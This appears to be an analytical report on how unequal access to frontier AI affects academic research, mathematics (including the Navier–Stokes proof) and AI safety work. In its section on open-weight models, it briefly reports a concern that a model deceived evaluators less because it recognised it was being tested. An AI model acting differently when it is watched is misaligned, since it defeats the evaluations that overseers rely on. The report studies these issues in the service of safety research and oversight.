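Because the models tend to recommend the same papers, they could still concentrate citations even if each researcher reads more widely. Suppose ten authors each cite five papers. Without AI, they all cite the same classic, which has 1,000 citations, and each adds four different obscure papers with ten citations each. With AI, all ten cite the same five papers, which have 100 citations each. The average citation count of their references falls from 208 to 100, so each author seems to have moved away from famous work. But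 together they now cite five different papers instead of 41. If Tomas wrote one of the 41 papers they no longer cite, he has lost a citation only because the models tend to recommend other papers.

A study of individual reference lists would miss this effect, so researchers would have to measure how many different papers a whole field cites, and how evenly citations are spread among them, as more of its authors use AI to choose references.

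### What publication records leave out about access

None of these studies records which models an author had access to. In the survey of scientists who program, 64% of those who named a tool chose ChatGPT, but the survey did not include a question about whether they paid for it. Nearly all the AI use the studies detected was also in writing, for which the free version of ChatGPT was good enough. Like the experiments that gave everyone the same tool, the publication records provide evidence about the use gap and the returns gap, but hardly any about the access gap.

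Liu and colleagues mainly studied use, and a difference in use is also the most likely reason men's output grew faster in Tang and colleagues' data. Authors whose languages are far from English had larger gains in output and journal placement, which is a difference in returns that favours people who started behind. The ICLR ratings also concern returns, but they favour people at prestigious institutions. *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* provides weak evidence on both use and returns. Hao and colleagues' results concern the returns to AI as a research method, which may depend as much on data and computing power as on the AI itself.

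An effect of unequal access would be easiest to see among people who all use AI. If expensive agents matter, the output of AI users at rich and poor institutions should have begun to diverge once agents came into use. Filimonovic and colleagues have data up to 2025, but they compared countries, career stages and fields, not institutional budgets. None of these studies follows authors who published more in 2023 to see whether they later won more grants and spent the money on better AI.

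## Research with unreleased models: mathematics and AI development

Publication records do not show which model an author used, but in September 2026 OpenAI described in some detail how it had solved a famous problem with a model that it uses internally and has not released. Ines and Tomas could not have gotten that model through any subscription or grant, so this is the widest kind of access gap.

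### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed in the equations grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company also released a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean had verified.

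OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

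The speed came from the amount of computation as well as the model. If the work could be divided perfectly, one agent would need a hundred years to do what 10,000 can do in 88 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. At $40 per million, the current price of output from GPT-6.2 Astra, that would cost $5.2 million, as much as an average NIH grant in the study described earlier would provide over twenty years. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried, about 300 billion, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Tomas could not have afforded to repeat the work even if OpenAI had sold access to the model.

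The Euler proof was probably far cheaper. If its agents wrote tokens at the same average rate, they produced about 0.7 billion, which would cost about $30,000 at the current Astra price. The true figure may be several times higher, because some of the 10,000 agents probably joined late, which would raise the rate per agent. A large grant could still cover it, so the main obstacle for an outsider was getting access to the model. Money was also a main obstacle for Navier–Stokes.

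OpenAI did not compare its model with a public one on the same problem. An earlier test, First Proof, allows a rough comparison using ten lemmas (smaller results that go into a larger proof). Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models proved two lemmas in the organisers' own tests. Over the following week, entrants, some of them using proprietary systems, at least partly solved up to eight. Some entrants were professional mathematicians, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

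### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released several related results, including a proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI, and had a Lean-verified Euler proof by 22 August, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had planned to make the proof more readable, but published early because OpenAI had learned of their progress. Buckmaster called one of the papers "AI slop" and apologised for it.

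Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof also used an outside force. He said almost nobody else was taking that route, and that a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to choose it within days. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and he asked whether the company had trained its model on them. He said he did not know and was not accusing anyone.

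OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and it offers another explanation for the route. The company gave the official problem's four versions, some of which allow an outside force, to different groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and could have found the idea in published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, on which both teams relied heavily.

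OpenAI was less definite about training data. It said in its announcement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models. According to Live Science, it also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If that is correct, the drafts of the August Euler proof had no influence, although older material might have.

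OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the Euler problem with an outside force, and says it offered them a joint announcement. Buckmaster declined its proposals, and the two sides describe their conversations differently. Outsiders cannot determine what happened to the data, but OpenAI itself says that a rumour about someone else's work prompted its effort.

Such a rumour is much more dangerous when a rival is very fast. Suppose Tomas has spent eleven months on a problem and needs one more. If a rival who needs six months hears about it and starts today, Tomas still finishes five months ahead. If the rival needs only four days, Tomas loses by almost four weeks. In the earlier model of a priority race, a lab that is 100 times as fast wins 100 races out of 101 when both start together. Here Tomas has an eleven-month head start, but he wins only if he is within four days of finishing.

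Alpöge works for an AI company, so he and Buckmaster were not typical outsiders, although Buckmaster described their collaboration as personal. They also remained competitive, and on 20 November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity without any outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

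Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa lost the chance to finish the programme they had started. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to do it themselves. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story, so leading experts still recognised where the ideas came from. It is not yet known whether that praise will help their careers as much as the proof would have.

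### Rumours and secrecy

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to finish it before the original project reaches its full potential. He argued that promising problems have become the scarce resource, so researchers have a reason to stop sharing theirs, which would reverse centuries of open science. Five days earlier, he had given Navier–Stokes as an example of a problem that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil as a source of further advances.

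Some young mathematicians say they have already become more secretive. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey in which one respondent was afraid to share ongoing work and another would no longer mention open problems or future directions in a paper. A third described a group that had shown unfinished work to a visiting graduate student. The group had agreed to use little AI, but the visitor later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

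If mathematicians stop discussing promising problems in public, Tomas can no longer learn about them from talks and papers, but Ines can still hear about them from colleagues down the corridor. Fear of a company's internal model could therefore increase the existing advantage of people with good contacts, even among those who never use such a model.

But scooping is older than AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, writes that he always thinks twice before discussing unfinished ideas. A faster rival can also choose to share the credit. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes how Aluna Rizzoli used an OpenAI model and a supercomputing cluster to find a mathematical object in 43 hours. The article's author and several collaborators had spent more than two years looking for it. Rizzoli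 invited them to write a joint paper.

### AGMAI's request to stop

By 21 September, OpenAI's internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company announced this before releasing the details, so for a time someone like Tomas could be working on a problem without knowing that OpenAI already had a solution.

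OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, who instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. On 29 September, AGMAI asked AI companies in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use.

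Most of the advice is about what companies should do with their existing and future results. AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible and fund the work of understanding them, with mathematicians deciding how to do that work. According to the mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026), the group also said that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. More than 600 people had replied to AGMAI's request for views, and a clear plurality, though not necessarily a majority, supported the recommendations.

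AGMAI also asked companies to publish the prompts, time and estimated cost behind each result, and to say how many problems of comparable difficulty their models had failed to solve. Without the number of failures, outsiders can't tell how far ahead an internal model is. A model that solves 100 out of 200 problems is a much greater threat to Tomas's project than one that solves 100 out of 10,000. In the September effort, OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one, although it moved agents away from the others partway through.

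On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 solutions, in line with the request to publish finished results. The release does not show whether the company had stopped testing new problems.

### Who gets to work with the results

Some academics have worked with an internal model's proof and published the result under their own names. One example concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could solve it for a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) showed that about n^1.9992 steps are enough. For a million numbers this saves only about 1% of the steps, leaving constant factors aside, but it refutes an assumption on which many other results depended. Vassilevska Williams explained in an October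 note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

Both were already leading specialists in this area. Companies have good reason to work with such people, who can quickly tell whether a proof is correct and why it matters. But if companies usually choose collaborators this way, researchers with strong reputations get access to new results that strengthen their reputations further. A single case cannot show how common this is.

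Partnerships could also help people who are less well known. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends lasting collaborations between universities, industry and government that put people first, particularly trainees. How much this would help Tomas depends on who selects the trainees and whether they come from a few famous departments.

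### What early-career mathematicians expect and pay

Brandenberger and colleagues at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students. Of the 266 who answered a question about their future, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics.

The researchers warn against treating this as a rigorous survey. They asked colleagues to forward the form to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and in group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. If people whose expectations had fallen were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up about 44% of those who saw the form. The question also didn't distinguish a slight fall in the probability from a large one. The form opened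 on 17 September, nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when people may have been unusually worried. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 solutions, which may have worried them more.

Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for an AI subscription, about 112 (62%) paid at least partly out of their own pockets. They make up 42% of the whole sample. Departments or universities paid for 23% of the 181, advisers or research groups paid for 20%, and AI companies gave 12% free access. The percentages add up to more than 100 because people could give several answers.

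DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that about 17% of all respondents used their stipends to pay $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. But the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues asked who paid, not how much, and it asked about models and payment in separate questions, so some people with a Pro plan may have had it through a research group. For someone paying full price, $200 a month is 6% of a $40,000 salary before tax. The essay *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) describes a fairly large gap between the free and $200-a-month versions, and says that most recent work using language models for research mathematics relied on expensive ones.

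Unequal access to computing power was among respondents' most widely shared concerns, whatever their general opinion of AI. One feared that if hiring criteria do not change, the job market will become a class struggle between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who cannot. Another avoided AI so as to learn to solve problems unaided, but worried that students who use it publish more and so look better to employers. These fears are plausible, but the survey did not track respondents' job searches, so it cannot show whether hiring committees reward better access or heavier use.

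### Could AI loosen the hierarchy?

Some mathematicians hope that AI will weaken existing advantages. *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026), an anonymous contribution to Proofs and Prompts, compares two doctoral students. One has a prominent adviser, frequent visitors and knowledgeable peers, while the other works on an unfashionable problem and has few people to ask. AI can explain a difficult argument, supply missing background and answer elementary questions without embarrassing anyone, so it gives the second student some of the support the first already has. The contributor admits that hiring committees may respond by relying more on pedigree, and that richer groups can use more powerful AI.

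This hope depends mainly on ordinary models, because a student does not need 10,000 agents to understand a paper. Tomas could therefore learn as much as Ines knows, but companies could still beat him to every result. He would gain most by working on problems that no company has noticed, which is another reason for secrecy.

Juhász makes a different argument against keeping AI away from important problems. When a model produces a proof that people can read and check, everyone can study it and build on its techniques. This would lower φ, the share of a gap that lasts, but it would not give anyone else credit for being first.

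Some AI-generated proofs are very hard to read, though. One survey respondent had been stuck for several weeks because of a relevant AI-generated paper whose human authors could not explain it clearly. In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude in about six weeks. It settles a question about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. According to DeepTech, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take 16 years. Mathematicians have begun writing a readable guide. Until they finish it, most people can use the result but will learn little from the proof.

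Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, expects access to widen. He compares OpenAI's system to Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The public could not use Deep Blue, but a phone program now plays much better. He thinks computation on the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort may soon be within reach of more people. He also objects that AI companies compete against their own customers with internal models and far greater resources. The chess comparison is less reassuring about credit, because only one team can be the first to solve a given problem, while chess players can start a new game.

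In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), the mathematician Alice Barbora Tumpach welcomes the change that AI may bring to the field, although she has no professional AI account. She proposes that every mathematics paper state what resources its author had. Researchers could then compare authors who had different tools to see how much access matters.

### When a company's best model helps build the next one

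Solving a mathematical problem ends the competition to solve it, whereas AI research produces better tools for further AI research. A company's best model can write code and help run experiments for its successor, which can then do the same work better. The company can use each model before anyone else does. Its lead would compound if each model added more to that lead than rivals could make up.

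The loop is weak if AI speeds up only the coding, because experiments and training runs still take time, like the laboratory work in the earlier example of two labs. Google DeepMind's October report fits this pattern. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its AI progress had not sped up significantly. An internal index of its models' capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

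In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Taken at face value, the October report suggests that κ, the strength of the feedback, was close to zero, while Kavukcuoglu's statement implies that it is positive. Neither source gives a value for κ. If φ is 0.8, a lead fades when κ is 0.1 but compounds when κ is 0.3, and an executive could reasonably call feedback of either strength a major factor.

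The two accounts may also describe different things. A company that improves its model by five points every three months releases models twice as often as one that improves by ten points every six months, but both progress at the same rate. Or the feedback loop may have become stronger since October. A steady rate of progress is also compatible with feedback, because progress might have slowed without AI's help if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

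If a company releases each model after the same delay and models improve at a steady rate, its lead over everyone else levels off, even if the models greatly speed up its research. This is what happens in the two-lab model with a constant access lag. The lead would compound only if internal models got further and further ahead of those on sale. Outsiders can rarely check whether they are, because companies seldom say when they first had a capability internally.

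Impressive results could drive a slower loop if they attract customers and investors who pay for more computing power. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, Gualtieri (2026) argues that the leading AI companies want to privatise scientific inquiry and sell it by subscription. AGMAI asked companies not to use mathematical results to market their models. But neither its advice nor OpenAI's account shows how much business the Navier–Stokes proof brought in, or whether that money improved the next model.

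Individual researchers can join this loop by taking a job at one of these companies. If Ines did, she could use models that Tomas cannot buy, including for work on AI safety, where outsiders' limited access is a separate problem. She would lose that access when she left but keep the credit for anything the company had let her publish.

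## Is AI safety research concentrating in a few organisations?

AI safety researchers study whether AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Like other scientists, they use AI assistants to write code and run experiments, but they also study AI models. Unlike a biologist, a safety researcher without the best model lacks a research subject as well as an assistant. If Ines joins an AI company and Tomas stays at his university, she gains a better assistant and better access to the models she studies.

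### What different kinds of work need

How much Tomas loses depends on his research question. He only has to ask a released model for medical advice to learn whether it gives dangerous answers, but he may need its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while answering) to learn why it does.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels by depth. With black-box access, a researcher can send questions to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may let the researcher train the model further on new data. With white-box access, the researcher can inspect and change the model's internal workings.

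The table applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself.

| Safety work | What it needs | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how a released model answers | Ordinary queries | Anyone with an account |
| Looking for rare failures in long tasks | A large token budget | Company staff and well-funded groups |
| Finding out how a model reaches an answer | Weights and activations | Company staff |
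| Testing for dangers before release | Early versions, ideally without safeguards | Company staff, some government institutes and chosen evaluators |
| Tracing a behaviour to its origin | Training data and versions saved during training | Company staff |
| Studying harm to real users | Records of conversations and incidents | Company staff |

Deeper access can also make research cheaper. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher with black-box access needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. Those attempts might cost about $1,000 with short questions, but $3 million if each is an agent run at $100, as in the earlier example. With grey-box access, a researcher who has a particular harmful answer in mind can calculate its probability from the probabilities of its words, without waiting for the model to produce it. This doesn't help with harmful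 answers that nobody has thought of.

### Papers and citations

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted the generative AI papers that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities published from January 2020 to March 2025. It defined safety and reliability research broadly, as any technical or policy work on reducing harm from AI or making models more reliable, before or after release. By this definition, the universities published 795 safety papers and the companies 383.

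The companies published fewer papers but received more citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, the companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations, after dividing the credit for joint papers.

A few papers can dominate such totals. The data seem to leave out OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI papers counted. Company papers may also attract citations because they describe the methods behind products that other researchers study. The figures show a large gap in citations, but not how much of it comes from better access, better work or better-known names.

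They also cannot show what share of all safety research the companies do, because the sample leaves out nonprofits, government institutes and every university outside the United States. The field as a whole has grown quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences, and found that safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. They defined safety more narrowly than Strauss and colleagues, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They classed research on discrimination as ethics, while Strauss and colleagues counted it as safety. Silva and Oduro did not separate companies from universities, and in a field growing this fast, companies could publish many more papers every year while their share fell.

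Companies also do research that they don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding work back from competitors. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers what three companies posted on their own websites up to 2025. The share of it about safety rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that the count missed a separate site where Anthropic posts much of its safety work, and that companies publish little of their research on making models more capable. A company's publications are therefore poor evidence of how it divides its effort between safety and other research.

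### Staff and computing power

Safety research looks much less concentrated when measured by staff than by citations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that have done technical safety research, with the equivalent of 645 full-time staff. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta employ 90 of them, or 14%. The largest employer is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, and the five largest organisations have 28% of the staff.

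New organisations do not seem to have been shut out either. Outside the big AI companies, 29 of the listed organisations had started since the beginning of 2023, and they employed 238 people. In safety policy and governance, OpenAI and DeepMind employed only 20 of the 489 staff.

However, the company figures may be far too low. The list's author estimated them from websites, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and called the results intuitive guesses. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, compared with 15 in the 2025 list.

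OpenAI is unlikely to have expanded its safety staff thirteenfold in a few months, so the two counts must define safety work differently. If Olson's figure replaced those in the 2025 list, the companies' share would rise from 14% to 41%. That may be too high, because a broader definition would add people at other organisations too. Each count also covers only one point in time. Showing that concentration is increasing would require applying the same definition to the same kinds of organisation over several years.

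Computing power is probably more concentrated than staff, but it is harder to count. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can more easily detect how much computing power a company has than whether it is doing safety or capability research. Some work is both, such as training a model to follow instructions, which can make it less likely to cause harm and also makes it easier to sell.

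### The terms of outside access

Developers mostly decide what outside evaluators can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current outside evaluations. Evaluators also get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

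The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators appropriate access, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in their RUSI report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, that the code does not define "appropriate access" in practice. One company could let evaluators only ask its model questions and read the answers, another could give them access to its model's weights, and both could say they had complied.

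Governments can get more access to models than independent researchers can. Hurel and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In June 2026 an American executive order set up a voluntary scheme for the government to preview some models before anyone else outside the company. A classified threshold determines which models it covers. In Europe the AI Office can require access by law, although RUSI notes that companies are wary of it because it is also their regulator. None of this gives Tomas access unless an institute hires him or shares what it finds.

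Anthropic and OpenAI have both run programmes that give outside researchers free credits for their models. Credits increase a researcher's token budget (the second row of the table), but they do not give access to weights, training data or unreleased versions, and the companies choose who receives them.

Researchers who test a model without permission risk having the company close their accounts or take legal action. To find out whether a safeguard works, they have to try to get around it, which can look just like misuse. Hurel and colleagues cite a proposal by Longpre and colleagues (2024) for a safe harbour, meaning a commitment not to punish people who test in good faith. Strauss and colleagues want protection for companies as well, because records of harm could be used against the companies in court. They compare this with American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious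 transactions and protects them from being sued for reports made in good faith.

Developers can also restrict research through the model itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's usefulness for developing rival language models. At first, if its systems detected that a user was researching language models, they weakened Fable's answers without telling the user. After protests, Anthropic said it would make such interventions visible, but it kept the restriction.

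A hidden intervention of this kind gives Tomas a worse assistant for his safety research and can spoil his measurements. If he tests how well Fable can train another model and it does badly, he cannot know whether it lacks the ability or Anthropic has weakened it. A visible intervention would remove that uncertainty, but he would still have a worse assistant. The restriction did not block all machine-learning work, since participants in METR's pilot used Fable 5 to speed up a fine-tuning script.

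### Should companies study their own models?

Critics of concentration worry most about companies judging their own products. A company that is about to launch a model loses money if its safety team finds a reason to wait, and outsiders often have to take its word for what the team found. According to Charnock and colleagues, after METR evaluated one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's own results. That assurance is useful, but METR could not check it without seeing the results. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies also plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight.

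A second worry is that companies will neglect questions that are bad for business. Strauss and colleagues found eight papers on misinformation from the companies and 53 from the universities. No paper from either group dealt with users becoming addicted to AI or forming relationships with it, although people had already sued over such harms. But the companies wrote 24 of the 52 papers on errors such as invented facts, so they did not avoid every awkward subject. Overall, the universities gave these and similar risks of AI in use only slightly more attention, with about 6% of their papers covering them, compared with 4% of the companies' papers.

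Moving research out of companies would not be enough to broaden it. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers at the ten conferences relied on automated measurements, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly. Researchers may choose automated tests because they are cheap to run and quick to publish, wherever they work. Universities may also lack the records needed to study harm to users, in which case better access could change what they work on.

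Dependence on companies might also discourage criticism. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may need the same company's permission to test its next model. This gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism, but it doesn't prove that they do. Google supported the RUSI report, for example, and the report still says that strict limits on access have prevented outsiders from doing meaningful tests.

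There are good arguments for doing much of this work inside companies. Ines can watch a model change during training and test it long before outsiders know it exists. If she finds a fault, she can ask the colleague who trained the model to fix it, while Tomas has to write to the company and may not get a reply. Each additional person with deep access also makes a leak more likely. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words can sometimes work out details of its design. A version without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack.

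Security concerns justify controlling outside access more than refusing it. A company can let evaluators run tests through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or invite them to work on its premises. Auditors in other industries already accept temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and logs of everything they open. These arrangements take staff time, though, and some of the technical tools are still too slow or awkward for large models. Insiders' familiarity with a model is harder to share, because even an evaluator with full access for 20 days has not seen the months of decisions that went into building it.

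### Moving in and moving out

Better access to models gives researchers a reason to join AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) write that friends and colleagues have left universities, including their own (Stanford and Texas), for these companies. They say that staff there use models months ahead of the public ones, and that AI agents do 3.1 days' worth of work for each day a typical OpenAI researcher works. The last figure comes from OpenAI and does not mean that researchers make discoveries four times as fast, because someone has to check the agents' work.

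The essay describes a movement but does not count how many people have moved. Strauss and colleagues describe academics joining companies and later returning. Whether they return affects how advantages compound. If Ines returns to a university after three years, she can teach students what she learned, within the limits of her contract. If the best people leave and stay away, universities lose teachers as well as researchers, and the next generation has a stronger reason to follow them.

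In autumn 2026 some staff left Anthropic and OpenAI over safety. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told safety-minded staff to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

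Others were trying to change their companies from within. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported on 2 October that elite researchers were leading a revolt at their own companies.

If many people followed Bengio's advice, safety research would become less concentrated, but fewer safety researchers could examine the newest models. Ines would be free to criticise her former employer and would know where to look for problems, but her knowledge would soon be out of date. She would give up little influence by leaving if managers ignored her findings, but if she could delay a dangerous release, her departure may do more harm than her later papers do good.

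### Are open-weight models enough?

However, Tomas largely doesn't need the companies for interpretability research, which tries to work out how models reach their answers, because he can download an open-weight model and look inside it as much as he likes. In the 2025 staff list, Anthropic has 40 staff in this category and nine other organisations have 82 between them. Outsiders rarely get the weights of closed models, so most of the 82 must depend on open ones.

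Open models are also good for developing tests. Charnock and colleagues draw on studies of open-weight models for some of the most probing methods they describe, such as altering a model's activations to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Some research questions are about open models themselves, such as how easily a criminal could strip the safeguards from one. Tomas can also keep his copy of the model, so others can repeat his experiment years later.

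However, a method that works on one model may fail on another. Suppose Tomas finds a pattern of activations that appears when an open model gives an answer it has marked as false. To test whether the pattern could also serve as a lie detector for Claude, he needs Claude's activations, or someone at Anthropic who will run the test and publish the result even if it embarrasses the company.

Evaluations depend much more on the particular model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived people in Apollo Research's tests, but Apollo worried that this was partly because the model could tell it was being tested. An experiment on an open model could show that this is possible and suggest how to detect it, but it could not show whether it had happened with Sonnet 4.5. Nor can researchers use an open model to find out whether a company's filters stop dangerous requests or what its chatbot has said to distressed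 users. Even if Tomas downloads an open model's weights, he may not get the training data, so he may be unable to trace a behaviour to its source.

Timing matters for dangers that appear only in the most capable models. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and an equally capable open-weight model follows three months later (invented figures). Ines, inside the company, can then study the model's inner workings seven months before Tomas, outside it, can study those of a comparable one. If the danger is that people will misuse the released model, Tomas starts three months too late to warn anyone before its release.

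The largest open models are also expensive to run. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes in its usual format, so Tomas would need at least eleven graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load it, and more to train it further. He can use a smaller model, as many academics do, but his results are even less certain to apply to the models most people use.

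## What could offset the gap, and how well each measure works

AI companies give some academics free subscriptions to their paid models, and several governments give researchers access to computers that can run open models. These measures mainly improve access to AI. Reputation would still affect who gets published and hired, so funders and journals would also have to make changes.

### OpenAI's free seats

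On 29 July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which was to give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free subscriptions through 2027. Under the original terms, set out in OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants had to work at a university with high research activity and could invite up to four collaborators from the same university. They got the strongest models OpenAI sold, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the access was roughly equal to a year of the $200-a-month Pro plan, so a full team of five received about $12,000 worth at list prices.

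OpenAI planned to start with 10,000 seats. By 10 August it had more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, so it put new applicants on a waiting list and announced a lottery among eligible applicants. If every team wanted five seats and every application was eligible, about 15% of applications won. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris, both among the most prestigious institutions in their countries, did not need the lottery because they already had access when the programme opened.

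In November OpenAI doubled its target to 200,000 researchers. Its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announces 50,000 new grants, awarded first come, first served, each covering the recipient and up to two collaborators. The grants provide ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, so a full team of three gets about $720 worth of access in a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers. The company said most pilot participants' usage would have fitted within the Plus limits, and the cheaper plan would let it reach more teams. By then 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined.

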